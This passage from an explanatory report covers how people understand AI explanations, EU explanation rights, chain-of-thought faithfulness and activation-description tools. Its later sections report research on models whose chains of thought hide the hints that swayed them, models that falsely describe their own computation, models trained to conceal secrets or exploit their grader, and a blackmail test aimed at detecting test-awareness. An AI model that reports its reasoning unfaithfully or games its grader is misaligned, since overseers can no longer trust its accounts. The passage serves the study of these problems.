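Before any explanation, managers with high AI literacy averaged about 2.3 right answers, compared with 2.8 for those with low AI literacy. Kalff and Simbeck measured literacy by asking people whether they could, for instance, explain how machine learning works, but did not check whether they actually could. The researchers suggest that some managers in the top group may have been overconfident. A test of actual knowledge could produce quite different groups, so the result does not show that knowing about AI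 makes people worse at reading a screen.

### What teaching and better interfaces can change

A little help can reduce some of these problems. About seven minutes with the full chatbot, which explained the limits and added another explanation, more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised. In the apartment-price experiments, a warning about unusual apartments removed the disadvantage of people who could see the model's coefficients. Interfaces can also supply facts that people would not think to ask for, as the written accounts of the car crashes did.

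However, a list of everything an explanation omits would overwhelm people. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describes what ten common kinds of explanation leave out. A counterfactual, for instance, shows which changes would alter one person's result, but not how the same changes would affect other people's results. The paper proposes pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, but it does not test the pairs on users.

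Showing people the whole model does not work either. Participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found a description of a model's architecture both hard to understand and not detailed enough. It is also unclear which kind of explanation is best. Counterfactual explanations lowered the scores of recruiters with low AI literacy. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations but made more accurate decisions with them. The improvement came mainly when the AI system's advice was right, so the counterfactuals may have helped by persuading people to follow good advice.

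Other limits come from the explanations themselves, so training readers doesn't remove them. SHAP can give the same scores to very different models, and one network can have several explanations that fit equally well. If a chart describes the network badly, an applicant who has learned to read it still can't use it to understand the network, and neither can the bank's own data scientists. Where a model as simple as the four-line loan formula predicts well enough, using it avoids this problem.

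### What European law entitles people to

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Its Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", which *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) cites as a reason to study explanations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves. Article 15, which is binding, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

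The EU's Court of Justice clarified this phrase in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people can demand a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court added that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

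That is a counterfactual, the kind of explanation that seven of nine people in the credit card interviews misread as a ranking of the factors that had mattered. A firm could therefore satisfy the court and still leave the customer with a false idea of how it made the decision.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and education. Article 13 requires the developer of such a system to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer also has to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. The recruiters in Kalff and Simbeck's study would benefit from this article if they understood the information they received.

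Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people affected by a decision can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, the article can also apply when a human made the final choice with the system's help.

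The Act does not define "meaningful". A recruiter might write, "Our software ranked you 40th of 50 applicants, mainly because you listed few of the required skills, and we interviewed the top ten." This is clear, and a rejected applicant could contest it. The recruiter can easily confirm the rank and the number of interviews. But the main reason given probably comes from a method like SHAP, and another method might have produced a different one.

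These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act, so its starting date is less clear. Since it covers only high-risk systems, people will probably have to wait until December 2027 to rely on it with confidence.

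## Explanations in ordinary language

Users who cannot read a SHAP chart can still understand an explanation in ordinary language. Language models write fluently about themselves, so people can ask a model why it gave an answer. Researchers have also trained models to describe another model's activations in words. Either approach could spare readers the mathematics if the explanations are accurate.

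### Asking the model

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The attribution graph discussed earlier showed a different method, in which some features estimated the sum at about 92 while others computed its last digit, 5.

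The model's reply is a sound argument that 95 is correct, but it is a false account of what the network did. The researchers attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, while a separate process of adjustment produces the features that do the adding, so the explanation need not match the method. The reply is still adequate for someone who only wants to check the answer, but it will mislead someone who wants to know how the network adds.

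### Hints that models use but do not mention

A chain of thought might be more reliable, because the model writes it before the answer and the answer can depend on it. Researchers test this by planting hints. They add a remark to a multiple-choice question, for example that an expert favours B, and compare the model's answer with the one it gives without the remark. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint:

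faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Turpin and colleagues published an early result of this kind in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found models were swayed by suggested answers and by patterns in the position of the right option, but never mentioned these in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a chain of thought includes everything that influenced the answer.

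Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its number of parameters did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9 percent for hints about what a user or expert believed.

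These rates also depend on the method used to decide whether a chain "mentions" a hint. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40 and 90 percent is too wide for the choice of method to explain.

Many readers see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for words related to a hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced the model's answer. In 55.4 percent of them, such words appeared in the model's thinking text but not in its answer, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither. About two thirds of the answers therefore contained no such words.

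Planted hints give researchers a right answer to compare a chain of thought with, but they test for only one kind of omission. A chain that mentions the hint could still misdescribe the rest of the computation. However, Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that chains of thought may help people notice dangerous behaviour even if they do not match the computation exactly.

### Two sentences that look alike

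Even a reader with the whole chain of thought cannot easily tell which parts of it mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition geometry problem. One step was about a possible error in how the model had set up the problem, and a later step was about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The two steps read much the same, but the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52 percent to about 94 percent.

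To measure this, the researchers cut the chain off after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it arrived at the same final answer:

importance of a step = share of matching answers after the step − share before it

For the second step, that is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. A chain of 300 steps needs about 15,000 such runs. Du and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what the measurements would have allowed.

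A model may also write much of its reasoning after the outcome is largely settled. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, did much better on mathematics problems when it wrote out long reasoning. Yet in 61 percent of those responses, the correct answer was already the more likely outcome at the first step and stayed so throughout. A reader who sees hundreds of steps of apparent deliberation could easily think those steps produced the answer.

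### Limited introspection

Models sometimes report correctly on their own activations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic studied this by adding to a model's activations a direction that represents a concept. The researcher knows which concept was added and can check the model's report against it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) summarises his finding that models can sometimes tell that someone is altering their activations, and can describe the concept. It also cites work by Li and colleagues in which models explained their own computations better than a different model could.

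These experiments show that a model's words can depend on its internal state, which the addition example might make readers doubt. But knowing that a model's reports are sometimes accurate doesn't help a lay user much. In an ordinary conversation, nobody has planted a concept to check the report against, so the user can't tell an accurate report from an explanation copied from the way people talk.

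Activations can also contain information that the model fails to report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the model Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's native language, a blogger's age group, and the period of a book. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, the model was more accurate when it read a second model's description of its activations than when it read the document itself.

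### Activation oracles

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that researchers have learned a lot from sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, but that these tools still produce complex output. A model that turns activations into sentences might solve this problem.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues start with a copy of the model they want to study. They record that model's activations at one or more tokens, and give the oracle a question in plain English with a placeholder token for each recorded list. Early in the oracle's own calculation, they add the recorded list to the activations at the placeholder:

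new activations = old activations + length of old × (recorded list ÷ length of recorded list)

The scaling makes every inserted list as strong as the activations already there. The oracle then writes an answer.

Training uses about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the original model had received, such as which tone to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the recorded tokens. For Qwen3-8B, training took only 10 hours on one H100 chip.

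Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles' accuracy on models with known secrets. Some of these models had learned to help a user guess a word, such as "gold", without saying it. The oracles named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the network's internals. But a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret tested. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracles were given only the activations for a person's name. The oracles for open models answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35 percent. The open models themselves answered more than 80 percent correctly when asked directly.

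An oracle's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. It isn't trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers when it has little information. The question can also suggest a plausible reply. When Anthropic researchers asked an oracle they had trained about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it offered an unrelated theory about making a brand name memorable. Simple rewording changed such oracles' test scores by up to 10 percent.

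Correct answers can be misleading too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. For example, it may recover the words "a wonderful film" and infer from them that a review is positive. The answer would be correct, but it wouldn't show how the original model had interpreted the review.

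### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder explains a model's activations without researchers having to know what to ask, as they must with an oracle. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it encodes the activations as a passage of English instead of a list of features.

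It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations at one token and writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activations. The score compares its error with that of a very crude guess:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean)

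If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off partway and writes what a language model would probably be keeping track of at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes descriptions without examples to copy, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activations well. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

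The descriptions can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original languages.

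Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description was connected to what the model did next. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", the word the model would use to end the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" only about half of the time, and some of the lines were odd, but this is better evidence of a connection than the description alone.

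### Descriptions that score well and are false

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text that had produced the activations. For all four autoencoders, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 percent of the claims. The descriptions still carried information about the text, since a second judge that saw only the description picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

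One source text said that the singer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text ended with someone's real name, but it gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Ellzell has the same ending as Grizzell, so even a wrong name may have helped the reconstructor.

A claim about what the model expects next might be true of the model even if the text doesn't support it, so the figure of 75 percent doesn't necessarily mean that three quarters of the claims are false. The test is still a reason to be cautious about names, quotations and other details that a reader could look up.

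Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score itself is the problem. Rebuilding an activation shows that the text contained enough information to identify it, not that the text described it correctly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cheese" whenever the activations concerned trains, and "violins" whenever they concerned tax. The reconstructor could learn these pairings and rebuild the activations perfectly, even though every description was false.

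Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information is mostly in the meaning of the text and not in odd wording. But this test would not catch the cheese code, because *fromage* identifies trains just as well. In a second, more reassuring test, deleting true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. The effect of deleting a single claim was too noisy to show whether that claim was true.

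More training does not reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about level as training went on, while Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three other models and saw unsupported claims increase. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they did this throughout training, however, the text became vague and full of hedges, making it less informative as well as harder to fault. They therefore used the judge only in a short final phase.

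### Descriptions that leave out the cause

People who ask "why" usually want a cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of activations supply one. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so for the inputs 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" had misled it, since the error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with those names but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs a and b.

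The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. The agent did no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. When a change did affect the behaviour, the autoencoder's text stated a cause only 0.6 percent of the time.

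This is a demanding test, and the same kinds of tool have helped investigators uncover secrets that researchers deliberately trained into models. It also offers a more practical way to find a cause. Anyone who can use the model can rename the inputs and rerun the prompt without seeing the model's activations. Running each version 30 times, with only one thing changed between them, requires some knowledge of experiments but no linear algebra.

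### What fluent text does to readers

Language models can also explain the charts that many people in earlier studies could not understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, November 2026) describes a study in which 128 people saw seven charts about the decisions of AI systems, including SHAP and LIME charts. Everyone saw each chart twice, once without an explanation and once with one by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They then rated two statements from 1 to 5.

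| Statement | Chart alone | Chart with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how the model works | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| I trust the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Both ratings rose for the seven charts combined, and they rose most among people with the least experience of such charts. But the study did not test whether anyone understood the charts better. Rozenblit and Keil's work on the illusion of explanatory depth gives reason to doubt such ratings. The German recruiters also rated a screen as more useful after additions that reduced their understanding of it.

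The rise in trust may not come from understanding. Truss and colleagues had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to present each chart as a tool for supporting decisions and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. Its explanation of a chart about faulty circuit boards stated that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. Reading this could increase someone's trust in the prediction even if they hadn't learned to read the chart.

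Length has a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, although the answers were no more accurate. A natural language autoencoder writes up to about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so its readers may be swayed in the same way.

### Checking the words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read these descriptions for their themes, distrust details, and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, a description got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. A careful lay reader could spot this error by comparing the description with the passage.

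Claims about what a model suspects or intends are much harder to check. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and did not take it. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers could not check directly whether the model suspected this, so they reasoned that if such descriptions track a real suspicion, they should become rarer when the tests look more realistic. They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to resemble ordinary use, and in every test the descriptions' references to testing became rarer or stayed at the same level. They also strengthened and weakened the direction in the activations that they associated with being tested, and the descriptions changed accordingly.

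The choice of layer also matters. Anthropic's researchers examined a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. Plain-English descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned this aim, while those from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the resulting habits. A reader could not have known from the second set alone that something was missing.

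Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript, at 500 tokens per description, would produce 5 million tokens of text, so investigators have to choose which tokens to describe. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, not counting the first stage. Both training and description require access to the model's activations, which the companies behind the leading chatbots do not give their users. A user who receives such a description can read it but has to rely on the company to have checked it.
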